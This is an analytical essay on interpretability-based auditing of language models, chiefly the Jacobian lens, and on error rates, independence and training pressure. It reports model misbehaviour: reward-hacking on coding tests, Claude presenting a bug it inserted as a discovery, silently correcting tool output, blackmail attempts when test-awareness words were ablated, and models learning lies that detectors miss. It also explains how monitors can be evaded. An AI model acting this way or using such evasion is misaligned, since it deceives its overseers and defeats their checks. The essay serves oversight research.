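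A third case involved a model that cheats on coding tasks, which MacDiarmid and colleagues had trained in three stages. They first fine-tuned it on synthetic documents describing ways to cheat. Reinforcement learning on coding tasks then taught it to cheat often and made it more broadly misaligned. Final safety training improved its behaviour in chats but not in agentic coding. Gurnee and colleagues compared the checkpoint from each stage with a clean model on 40 ordinary coding prompts. They started each reply with "I" and counted words such as "fake", "trick" and "secretly" in the lens's top ten. They found almost none in the clean model but many in the other three, even when the user had only asked for a function to check credit-card numbers.

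The count was already substantial after training on the synthetic documents, before any reinforcement learning. A high count therefore doesn't show whether a model has learned to cheat or has only been trained on texts about cheating. Half of the prompts also gave the model no test to cheat on. In those conversations, the words may accurately reflect the model's disposition, but if they set off an alarm meant to catch deceptive replies, it would be a false alarm.

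Audits of Claude Opus 4.6 produced both well-timed and misleading readings. After failing to find a bug in an operating-system kernel, the model decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" at the comma where the model changed course and "fake" on the verb "add", before the model had written anything about deception. In another transcript, a tool returned a wrong value and the model silently replaced it with the right one. The lens showed "hiding" before the tool had returned anything, when the model had nothing to hide. Gurnee and colleagues attribute this reading to the system prompt, which described tool calls as private.

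### The blackmail test

In the best-known audit scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant. It learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to decommission the model that day. While the model read about the affair, the lens showed "leverage" and "scandal". Just before its reply, the readout included "leverage", "threatening", "murder" and "solution". "Fake" and "fictional" had appeared early in the prompt, which suggests that the model represented the situation as artificial.

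Gurnee and colleagues tested whether this recognition affected the model's behaviour by ablating 28 words and word fragments, such as "fictional", "simulation" and "benchmark", throughout the workspace layers. They ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each, with and without the edit. The share of runs in which the model wrote that it was being tested fell from 71 to 3 percent. It attempted blackmail in none of the 180 unedited runs and in 13 of the 180 edited ones, or 7 percent. In most of the edited runs it still refused, usually on the grounds that blackmail is wrong.

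Nanda's doubt about edits followed by long written answers applies here, because the edit may only have stopped the model from writing certain words. He suggests that deleting those words from the output vocabulary might also have made the model talk about tests much less.

The unedited runs provide some evidence against the simplest version of the objection. The model did not mention a test in 29 percent of them, or about 52 runs, and it attempted blackmail in none of those. If silence alone led to blackmail at the rate seen in the edited runs, about four attempts would be expected among the 52, and the chance of seeing none would be about 2 percent. This evidence is not decisive, because the runs come from only six prompts and the model may have stayed silent mainly when it had other reasons to refuse.

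Banning the 28 words from the output without touching the activations would be a more direct test. If the blackmail rate then rose to about 7 percent, the missing words would explain the whole effect. Ablating 28 unrelated words would show whether any edit of this size raises the blackmail rate. The published experiment compares the ablated runs only with unedited ones.

The scenario also shows how an accurate reading can produce a false alarm. An alarm triggered by the words "leverage" and "threatening" in the readout would have flagged a model that didn't attempt blackmail in any of 180 unedited runs.

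### Why a concept can be missing from the readout

The Spanish-to-French swap showed that Claude can do some tasks without using J-space, so a concept missing from the readout may still affect what the model does. Gurnee and colleagues say they cannot predict whether a model will use J-space for an arbitrary task. The absence of words related to a form of deception is therefore hard to interpret. It is reassuring if that deception normally needs the workspace but means little if the deception has become automatic, and for most tasks nobody knows which is the case.

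Concepts without a one-token name are also hard to find. "Prompt injection" appears as two separate words, "blackmail" only as "black", and "photosynthesis" as "phot". On 126 two-step questions whose hidden concept was one to four tokens long, the lens's success fell sharply as the concept got longer. The regression-like lens that Gurnee and colleagues built for longer words did about equally well at every length, but it covers only about 12,700 words chosen in advance. When the model's next word was on that list, this lens ranked it in its top ten at the final layer only 67 percent of the time.

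Another tool, the oracle lens, uses one trained model to propose short phrases and another to turn each phrase into a direction. In the blackmail transcript, it produced "blackmail him by revealing" where the Jacobian lens produced only "black". Its phrases account for 31 percent of the variance in activations on average, after rescaling to give all directions similar weight. It takes much more compute because it requires fine-tuning two extra models.

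Even a complete list of concepts would not show how they fit together. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a readout that contains "spider", "legs" and "eight" but does not show that the spider has eight legs. In an audit, the missing relations can be the ones that matter most. "Threatening" and "murder" could mean that the model is considering a threat, regards its own shutdown as a killing, or has thought of coercion and rejected it. Gurnee and colleagues take the words as a sign that the model is considering coercion. This is plausible, but they base it on the order of events in the transcript as well as on the list.

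At some positions, the top words make no sense to a human reader. The cause could be noise from the averaging, a concept without a one-token name, or real content that nobody has recognised. Gurnee and colleagues say most positions in the workspace layers are readable, but they haven't measured how many are not.

The lens may also miss content in the first third of the network, where its readout is almost entirely unreadable. The averaged Jacobian relates each layer to the end of the network, and this approximation may be too crude over such a long distance. A layer can seem empty only because the tool used to read it is limited. When Wang and Reid asked a model to describe a scene without using the word "ball", the Jacobian lens gave the unnamed sport a probability of 0.54 halfway through the network, while the logit lens showed only fragments of punctuation in the same activation.

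Averaging can hide a concept in the readable layers too. Suppose a direction that represents irony makes the word "great" more likely in half of all contexts and less likely by the same amount in the other half. Its average effect on "great" is zero, although the model uses it every time. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) studies this dependence on context. It predicts the lens's behaviour from a hidden variable's magnitude and its coherence across contexts and distances in the text, and tests these predictions in small systems where the hidden variables are known.

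### The lens depends on the text used to fit it

The readout also depends on which passages the researchers average over. *Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) fitted separate lenses on English and Chinese web text and used them to read the same activations. On the open model Ministral-3-8B, the two lenses ranked different words first for 64 to 100 percent of 80 prompts, depending on the layer. Two lenses fitted on different samples of the same language disagreed on only 1 to 10 percent. On Qwen3.5-9B, English and German lenses disagreed on up to 87 percent of prompts.

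The two lenses often gave words for the same concept in different languages. For a Chinese question about the capital of the United Kingdom, the English lens gave "London" and the Chinese lens gave the city's Chinese name. To check how common this was, He and colleagues split each word's score into contributions from shared features, such as one that supports both names for the city. When the lenses' top words differed, the same feature contributed most to both in 44 percent of cases on the Qwen model and about 60 percent on Ministral. In the remaining cases, the words may have differed in more than language.

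These results weaken one conclusion of the workspace paper. Gurnee and colleagues found English words in the readout when Claude answered a question in Chinese, and suggested that the model in some sense "thinks in English". A lens fitted on other text might have shown Chinese words. They have stronger evidence from an experiment in which swapping the English words "big" and "long" changed the Chinese answer, but they did not try the same swap with a lens fitted on Chinese.

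An alarm that relies on a list of English words may stop finding matches when someone refits the lens on different text. The fitting text could also affect safety-related words within a single language, for example if it seldom mentions oversight or testing. He et al. propose an experiment on this but have not run it. Gurnee et al. tried several variations on their fitting text and found no meaningful improvement, but they don't report comparing languages.

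### Sentences instead of words

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, avoid some of these problems by describing an activation in sentences. One model, the verbaliser, writes the description, and a second model, the reconstructor, uses only that description to estimate the original activation. Training adjusts both models together to make the estimate as accurate as possible.

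The descriptions can express relations and concepts that take several words. But the training rewards text that helps rebuild the activation, even if the text is false. If the verbaliser wrote "the user is a lawyer" for every activation that involved contracts, the reconstructor could learn to translate this sentence back into an activation about contracts, whether or not the user was a lawyer. Gurnee and colleagues warn of this risk. They expect their oracle lens to produce less invented text because they train its reconstructor beforehand and then freeze it, so it can't adapt to invented phrases. The Jacobian lens has no trained verbaliser that could produce such text, but its words can still be misleading.

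NLAs have helped find test awareness that a model does not mention. In a set of automated audits of Opus 4.6, Anthropic's researchers applied an NLA at the start of every reply, about 94,000 positions in all, and had a language model grade the descriptions. The method flagged 198 positions, or 0.2 percent, where the description indicated that the model believed it was being tested but its output did not.

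Gurnee and colleagues then tested whether the Jacobian lens picks out the same positions. They scored each position by how strongly the readout favoured "fictional" and "simulation" over a hundred unrelated words. A flagged position had an 85.3 percent chance of scoring higher than one of the 594 unflagged positions (a measure called the AUC, for which chance is 50 percent). When the researchers rewrote the eleven sets of test prompts to look like real usage, the score fell on all of them, though the drop was statistically clear on only eight.

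Agreement between two tools is weaker evidence of their accuracy than agreement with the truth. Nanda is not fully convinced that NLAs are a good way to detect test awareness, and he suspects that NLAs and the lens both rely on the same structure in how models represent words. He would still become moderately more confident that a model had silently recognised a test if the lens indicated this.

A comparison of automated investigators using different tools has the same weakness. The investigators judged 18 claims about what Opus 4.6 was thinking in six transcripts. They did about as well with the lens as with an NLA on four transcripts, and worse with the lens on the other two. In one of those two, a user wrote in English about drinking vodka late at night, and the model unexpectedly answered in Russian. According to the NLA, the model had represented the user as Russian from the start of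 the message, before the word "vodka". The lens showed nothing Russian at those positions, so the investigator rejected the claim and lost points.

The lens may have missed the concept, or the NLA may have invented it. The scoring can't show which happened, because the reference answers came from the earlier NLA study. The lens investigator was also limited to one layer, to match the NLA, although its instructions recommended checking several. The result suggests that the lens can replace a more resource-intensive tool in many investigations, but it doesn't establish how often either tool is right.

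### What a baseline would need

A baseline needs known rates of false alarms and misses that still hold after the model changes. Measuring those rates requires a source of truth that doesn't come from another interpretability tool.

Researchers can check whether the readout misses hidden steps in reasoning, because they can write questions whose intermediate steps they know. The six sets of prompts that Gurnee and colleagues used to compare lenses give a rough miss rate, though only for concepts with a one-token name. It is harder to establish whether a model has recognised a test. Asking the model changes its input, and knowing that a prompt came from a benchmark doesn't show that the model recognised it.

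Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained a model to signal when it believes it is being evaluated. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models that add a section sign (§) to a reply whenever they hold this belief, then told the model that it belonged to this family. Further training kept the sign but removed most talk about tests from the model's reasoning.

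The sign depended strongly on what the prompt said about testing. On HarmBench's harmful requests, it normally appeared in 5 percent of replies. It appeared in 94.3 percent when the system prompt stated that this was an evaluation, and never when the prompt stated that it was not. Without such hints, the sign mostly followed the format of the question. It appeared in 99.7 percent of replies to MMLU's multiple-choice questions, but seldom in safety tests, where the original model had more often commented on the user's intentions. The sign therefore identifies exam-like questions well but staged scenarios, like the blackmail test, poorly.

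Donnelly and colleagues fitted a Jacobian lens on the original model and used it to read the fine-tuned model just before it began to reason. They tried 22 ways of turning the readout into a score, including Anthropic's.

| Test set | AUC, Anthropic's score | AUC, best of 22 scores |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat (conversations with real users) | 0.676 | 0.821 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.542 | 0.777 |
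| EvalAwareBench | 0.519 | 0.657 |
| Triggers | 0.446 | 0.516 |
| Median | 0.531 | 0.717 |

With Anthropic's score, the lens did little better than chance. The right-hand column overstates the lens's performance, because the researchers chose the best score using the same four sets they report. The result on BBH is also doubtful, because its prompts began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicted the sign with an AUC of 0.973. The other methods were no better. The best linear probe had a median of 0.661, and a model trained to answer questions about activations had 0.632.

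The gap between 0.853 and 0.531 shows how much measured accuracy depends on the model and on what counts as the truth. The experiment can't separate three things that could explain the low figure: the lens came from an earlier version of the model, the model may not have recognised the test before it started reasoning, and the training may have turned the sign into an automatic response that doesn't involve the workspace.

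Even an AUC of 0.853 would be too low for an alarm, because silent test awareness is so rare in the NLA data. If the scores of flagged and unflagged positions followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that caught half of the 198 flagged positions would also catch about 7 percent of the others, giving roughly 6,500 false alarms for 99 correct ones. A stricter threshold with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent would catch about 40 flagged positions and raise about 940 false alarms. An investigator could use such a score to choose which transcripts to read first, but not to decide that a model was aware of a test.

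A simple threshold on the lens score would also do badly in real traffic, because some evaluations score no higher than ordinary conversations. Gurnee and colleagues found that only ten of sixteen evaluations scored higher than internal conversations on Claude.ai, and twelve scored higher than internal coding sessions. Nanda expects many false positives in general and asks for more data on how common they are.

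### From one checkpoint to the next

Although each lens is specific to one checkpoint, researchers reuse lenses on later ones. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) fitted a lens on the original Qwen3-8B and used it on fine-tuned versions, counting words related to falsehood in the readout while the models repeated false statements. A version trained on documents that presented a false fact as true showed few such words for that fact but still showed them for other false facts, so the old lens had not simply stopped working on the new model. This is encouraging for reusing a lens after light fine-tuning, but it doesn't show that the error rates stayed the same.

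A little algebra shows what an old lens can miss. Let $h$ and $h'$ be the activations of the old and new checkpoints on the same text, and $J$ and $J'$ their lens matrices. Leaving out the norm step and assuming that the unembedding matrix has not changed, the difference between the two models' proper readings is

$$J'h' - Jh = J(h' - h) + (J' - J)h'$$

A lens fitted before fine-tuning and applied to both models shows how the activations changed, but not how later layers' use of them changed. If fine-tuning made later layers less likely to turn an internal representation of deceiving into the word "deceive", the old lens would still show the word, while a refitted lens might not. Reading the new checkpoint with both lenses would reveal the difference. Nobody appears to have published a systematic comparison of this kind, so it is unknown how far training can go before an old lens becomes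 unreliable.

Refitting a lens takes relatively little computing time. He et al. needed about 11 hours on one graphics processor to fit a lens to a 9-billion-parameter model using 100 passages. Nanda's team fitted one to a 397-billion-parameter model using four passages in about an hour on eight larger processors. But measuring the new lens's error rates requires labelled examples, and labels like the section sign require several further stages of training, so the resulting model differs somewhat from the one the developer wanted to check.

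## Keeping a readout independent of the model it checks

Suppose a developer fits a new lens, measures its error rates, and then finds "deceive" in the workspace of a model that is due for release. The lens was useless if the developer releases the model anyway. But if the developer changes the training in response, the lens will have influenced the next model, and a clean reading from that model will be weaker evidence than one from the first model would have been.

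How much pressure a reading puts on the model depends on how the developer responds to it. If the reading is used as a penalty in the loss, it directly affects how the weights are updated. A team might instead use the reading to find a cause, such as a faulty coding test that rewards cheating, and fix the test. This puts much less pressure on the model, because the test would be worth fixing whatever the lens showed. Abandoning the model and its training method creates almost no pressure, but few developers will do that because of one word in a readout.

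### How a test set wears out

Data analysts have a similar problem. They set aside part of their data, called a holdout set, to check conclusions drawn from the rest. The holdout set gives a fair estimate if it is used once. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) showed that an analyst who keeps reusing it can overfit to it.

A simulation used 20,000 examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by chance, and kept half as the holdout set. No classifier can predict such labels on new data with more than 50 percent accuracy. The simulated analyst looked for attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both halves, and combined 500 of them into a classifier that scored over 63 percent on both. Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, compares the danger of reusing a holdout set to a cartoon in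 which scientists test one colour of jelly bean after another for a link with acne until one colour passes.

Dwork and colleagues propose letting the analyst access the holdout set only through an algorithm called Thresholdout. The analyst submits a result from the training data. If the holdout set gives nearly the same result, the algorithm only confirms the match. Otherwise, it returns the holdout result with random noise added and counts that answer toward a limit. Once the limit is reached, it stops answering. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the false 63 percent.

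A second argument in the same paper shows why it helps to reveal little. Suppose that, for a model chosen in advance, a test set has probability $\beta$ of giving a badly wrong estimate. If the developer chooses the model after seeing earlier results, and those results could have come out in $N$ different ways, then

$$P(\text{test set is badly wrong about this model}) \le N\beta$$

For a measured rate, about 730 independent test cases bring $\beta$ down to one in a million, if "badly wrong" means off by more than 10 percentage points. With that $\beta$, after 19 audits that each report only pass or fail, $N$ is $2^{19}$, or 524,288, and the bound is 52 percent. If the developer retires the test set at the second failure, only 191 histories are possible and the bound is 0.02 percent. If each audit reports a score from 1 to 100, $N$ is $10^{38}$ and the bound guarantees nothing. These are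 worst cases, and real developers do not use every bit of information they receive.

### Where an audit differs from a holdout set

Auditing a model with the lens is like testing it repeatedly on a holdout set, since the developer sees the result, changes something and comes back, so the same precautions apply. An auditor can report a verdict instead of the full list of words, and replace the prompts after a fixed number of failures.

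But the theorem only ensures that the reading on the test prompts is a fair estimate of the reading on other prompts of the same kind. The reading can still be wrong. For example, the Jacobian lens cannot output "prompt injection" because the phrase is two words, and testing it on ten thousand fresh prompts would not change that. Fresh data fixes an overused holdout set, but checking a lens that no longer matches the model requires new labels or a different tool.

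The theorem also assumes that someone draws the test cases at random and in sufficient number, whereas the blackmail test on Claude Sonnet 4.5 used six versions of one story. Keeping results secret would also hide the detail that makes the lens most useful. When Claude ignored fabricated search results about Anthropic, investigators learned from seeing "fake" and "injection" at particular places in the transcript, and they would have learned very little from a bare "fail". A developer could read the lens's full output on some prompts and receive only a pass-or-fail verdict on others, although both sets would still depend on one tool.

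### Whether to train on internal readings at all

Zvi Mowshowitz argues that developers should never use a readout in training, because doing so destroys the means of seeing whether the training worked. Bronson Schoen wants developers to keep at least one detector out of training. He expects companies to adopt any useful method until somebody proves that it causes obfuscation, which worries him because he thinks the burden of proof should be reversed. He points out that it took a whole paper from OpenAI to make the case that training on written reasoning causes obfuscation.

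Goodfire proposes training on some tools and keeping the rest out of training. A more permissive view is that training on a tool is safe if the tool captures the real mechanism behind a behaviour. The blogger williawa thinks simple probes are easy to evade because they read only a small part of that mechanism. By that reasoning, a model could evade a tool that read the whole mechanism only by changing the mechanism itself, but no such tool exists for deception. Steven Byrnes defends using interpretability in a reward function for some possible kinds of AI, but takes no position on language models.

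Neel Nanda argues for researching the question more than for any of these answers. He does not know whether such training would be good for frontier models, and he thinks the way to find out is to try it on small ones. He expects the damage to later audits to depend on the training's purpose, with less damage from training a model out of a clumsy coding habit than from training it against deception. He also doubts that the reserved test is worth much yet, because he knows of no lie detector he trusts.

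Nanda is more worried about probes that developers refit during training than about fixed ones, because he guesses that refitting keeps up the pressure until no probe can find the concept. Libon and colleagues found evidence against this: they refit their probes throughout training, and new linear probes still worked afterwards. Their models were small and the training was limited, so he may still be right about longer runs.

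### Goodfire's case for steering what a model learns

Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* proposes using interpretability to show what each training example is about to teach a model, so that developers can choose what it learns. Goodfire illustrates this with text in which someone does arithmetic while talking like a pirate. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks an activation down into a few active features out of a large learned set, and gives each feature $i$ a score:

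$$s_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} a_{i,t}\; f_i^\top g_t$$

Here $f_i$ is the feature's direction, $a_{i,t}$ is its strength at position $t$, and $g_t$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation there. The features with notable scores include features for arithmetic and pirate talk, but also for encouraging language and sentences that begin with "So". A developer might want to keep the arithmetic and discard the rest.

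Goodfire concedes that the obvious way to do this, deleting the pirate directions from the gradient, fails because the model finds another way to represent pirate talk. Goodfire prefers methods that avoid "fighting backprop" and names preventative steering as one inspiration.

Goodfire's most detailed evidence is about hallucination. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model, to find factual claims in the model's long answers and estimate which were false. When a probe flagged a claim, the model had to decide in a separate context whether to maintain, retract or correct it. Two more probes scored the retractions and corrections, and their scores formed part of the reward for reinforcement learning. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, provided the labels for all the probes.

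The complete system produced 58 percent fewer hallucinations than the original model. Of those 58 points, 10 came from the trained model making fewer false claims on its own, 35 from inserting corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, which made the rest of the answer more careful, and 13 from the corrections themselves. The trained model made about as many claims per answer as before (63.4 against 63.6), so it had not simply become vaguer. Scoring with probes for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800 in computing, whereas Prasad and colleagues estimate that scoring with Gemini would have cost about $344,000. This saving is the kind of reason for adoption that Schoen has in mind.

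### What the frozen copy protects

Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model, which read the text the trained model wrote. The trained model could not improve its score by shifting its own activations, because the probes used only the frozen copy's activations. After training, in a test on one training run, they also applied the probes to the trained model's activations to pick the best of 32 attempts. The share of successful corrections and retractions was essentially the same as with the frozen copy.

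This stops the model from evading the readout by altering its activations, but not by altering its wording. Cundy and Gleave's lie detector also read an unchanged model, and the model they trained learned to tell lies that the detector missed. The results probably differ because Cundy and Gleave's set-up rewarded an undetected lie more than the truth, while Goodfire's gave no extra reward for a false claim. The hallucination result is therefore encouraging for problems where the model gains nothing by misbehaving, but much less informative about problems where it does gain, such as cheating on coding tests. Prasad and colleagues themselves say that more optimisation might change the outcome.

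Using a frozen copy also loses some of the advantage of internal readings. A Jacobian lens on the original model would show a developer how that model interprets the new model's text. If training had given the new model a hidden aim, the original model would not have it, so its workspace would show the aim only if the text revealed it.

The evaluation was not fully independent either. Gemini labelled the examples that trained the probes, and nearly the same procedure graded the final answers, so a mistake Gemini makes consistently could count as a success at both stages. The researchers checked labels by hand to reduce this risk.

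### The part of the model that a tool leaves out

Critics of Goodfire's approach object that choosing among the parts of a gradient is safe only if someone can interpret all of them, because otherwise the training pressure moves into the unlabelled parts. The failure of simple deletion supports this objection. If pirate talk still lowers the loss after a developer has removed the labelled pirate features, further training tends to rebuild it from whatever remains.

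Goodfire replies that whether training gets around such modifications is a matter for experiment, and reports some that it has not gotten around so far, in some cases over billions of tokens of reinforcement learning. A better reason to expect some methods to hold is that the critics' argument requires the data to keep rewarding the trait. If preventative steering supplies the trait during training, there is little pressure left for the model to develop it elsewhere. The steering vector could still be mislabeled, like the "hallucination" vector that mostly affected refusals in Tang and colleagues' tests.

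Goodfire would use some interpretability tools only in training and reserve others for testing, so that the tests stay independent. Training tools run constantly and must use little compute, so it suggests sparse autoencoders and similar decompositions. A final test can be slower, so it could use models trained to answer questions about activations, or automated investigators with plenty of time. Goodfire admits that all these solutions are still hypothetical. It also admits that the most successful tools so far share an assumption about how networks represent concepts, which limits how independent the two groups can be.

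The Jacobian lens takes little compute to run and is differentiable, so it would count as a training tool under this division. A developer who wanted to reserve it for audits would have to deliberately keep it out of training.

### What developers do with internal readings

Google says it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. It is unclear whether Google, Anthropic or OpenAI has committed to a similar rule for internal readings. More is known about how Anthropic uses these readings.

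Anthropic's system card (a published safety report) for Claude Mythos Preview describes large-scale monitoring of internal activations in transcripts from reinforcement learning. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the card, an automated system flags transcripts in which features such as deception reach the 99th percentile. It found episodes of manipulation and of bypassing security during training. In one, a feature for guilt and shame was active while the model proposed emptying some files instead of deleting them.

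A percentile cutoff is a sensible way to choose transcripts for people to read. But if the system recomputes it on each run, it will flag about the same share of transcripts however well or badly the model behaves. The number of flags therefore can't measure progress though, usefully, nobody can lower it by optimising. Pressure to optimise against the readout arises later, when the developer acts on flagged episodes. Repairing a task that rewarded bypassing security is fairly safe, but removing every flagged transcript from the training data would favour behaviour that the features don't detect.

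### Steering a model that is already in use

A developer could also use J-lens vectors to suppress an unwanted concept whenever it appeared in a deployed model, without changing the weights. Mowshowitz accepts interventions in J-space for research, and detectors with some reluctance, but writes that steering deployed models this way "seems like an obviously hostile move". He argues that models can detect this steering, and that acting on their internals in ways they neither approve nor control causes worse problems than it solves.

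The evidence that models can detect edits to their activations is mixed. Claude Opus 4.1 usually missed injected concepts, but fine-tuning can make models far better at detecting them. Steering with the lens also has a practical problem, whether or not one accepts the point about hostility. If a developer removes "deceive" from every activation, the lens will stop showing "deceive" at the edited layers, whatever the model is doing. The developer can then no longer use the lens to check whether the edit worked, and needs another way to monitor the model.

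### When a second tool helps

A second tool is useful to the extent that its mistakes are unrelated to the first tool's. If tools $A$ and $B$ both raise an alarm, the odds that the model really is doing the thing in question, $T$, are

$$\frac{P(T \mid A,B)}{P(\bar T \mid A,B)} = \frac{P(T)}{P(\bar T)} \times \frac{P(A \mid T)}{P(A \mid \bar T)} \times \frac{P(B \mid A,T)}{P(B \mid A,\bar T)}$$

where $\bar T$ means that it is not. The last factor is what the second tool adds.

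The alarm for silent test awareness would catch half of the true cases and wrongly flag 7 percent of the other positions, giving 99 correct alarms and roughly 6,500 false ones. If a second tool has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently, both tools flag about 50 true cases and 460 false ones. With a third such tool, all three flag about 25 true cases and 32 false ones, and an alarm is worth taking seriously. But if the second tool repeats half of the first one's false alarms, both flag about 50 true cases and 3,300 false ones, so an alarm from both is no more reliable than an alarm from one.

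For its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic experimented with several tools side by side: activation oracles (models that answer questions about activations), sparse autoencoder features, and attribution graphs, which trace how features influence one another and the output. The figures above show that such a set of tools still needs a measurement, on labelled cases, of how often the tools are wrong together. Two lenses that both depend on the unembedding matrix are unlikely to be independent of each other.

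Ideally, a reading leads to evidence that people can check without any interpretability tool. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and descriptions from natural language autoencoders helped researchers at Anthropic find the training data responsible, which a sceptic can read. When Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, the descriptions indicated that it was considering how to avoid detection. The cheating itself was on record, and the tool added only the interpretation of what the model was considering.

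### Why the evidence may have to be behavioural

Redwood Research argues that evidence from a model's internals could persuade the people who have to act, but only if the readings also predict what the model does. Suppose a well-tested detector indicates that a proposed action would have terrible consequences that are not accidental, but no human can understand why, even after an explanation. Redwood doubts that a company would withdraw a valuable model because of this. It expects the same scepticism towards a deception probe that responds suspiciously often.

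This claim is about persuasion, and a reading can be correct without persuading anyone. Still, the scepticism is reasonable for now, because a company that withdrew Claude Sonnet 4.5 over its readout in the blackmail test would have acted on a false alarm.

Redwood sees other uses for a detector even if some people are not convinced by it. It can guide a search for inputs on which the model visibly misbehaves. Staff who believe it can take more precautions when they use the model. A company could also commit in advance, perhaps by contract, to a particular response if the detector raises an alarm, so that nobody has to win the argument under commercial pressure. Such a commitment would require known error rates, which the Jacobian lens does not yet have.

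### What outside assessors can see

A developer that runs its own audits also decides which results to publish and how many failed attempts to mention. Outside assessors with enough access could make the check more independent. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model is inadequate, partly because some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses the model internally, before release. Assessors who see only the final model also can't tell how many earlier versions failed.

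In October 2026 Anthropic gave a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, what Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls employee-like access. Anthropic wants its evaluators to hold no equity in the company and not to depend on it financially. The first results appeared in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR was free to share its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was able to disclose the redactions. The assessment covered how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, so it did not test whether outsiders can check a reading of a model's workspace.

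OpenAI followed in November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz agrees in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), though he welcomes the choice of assessors.

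Under the terms he quotes, METR gets samples of checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, with selected checkpoints and training data. They will study, among other things, whether reasoning about subverting oversight would be detectable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses its right to explain publicly what limited its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing how well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviours such as deception. This review does not require reading activations.

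Goodfire's task is the one built around model internals, which its researchers will analyse to monitor and debug training runs. The findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. It may well make the models safer, but it sends internal readings to the people who train the next model, so those readings can't also serve as a held-out test. An assessor in the role of Thresholdout, by contrast, would keep its own prompts and labels, fit its own lens to each checkpoint, tell the developer only whether the model had passed, and publish the number of attempts.
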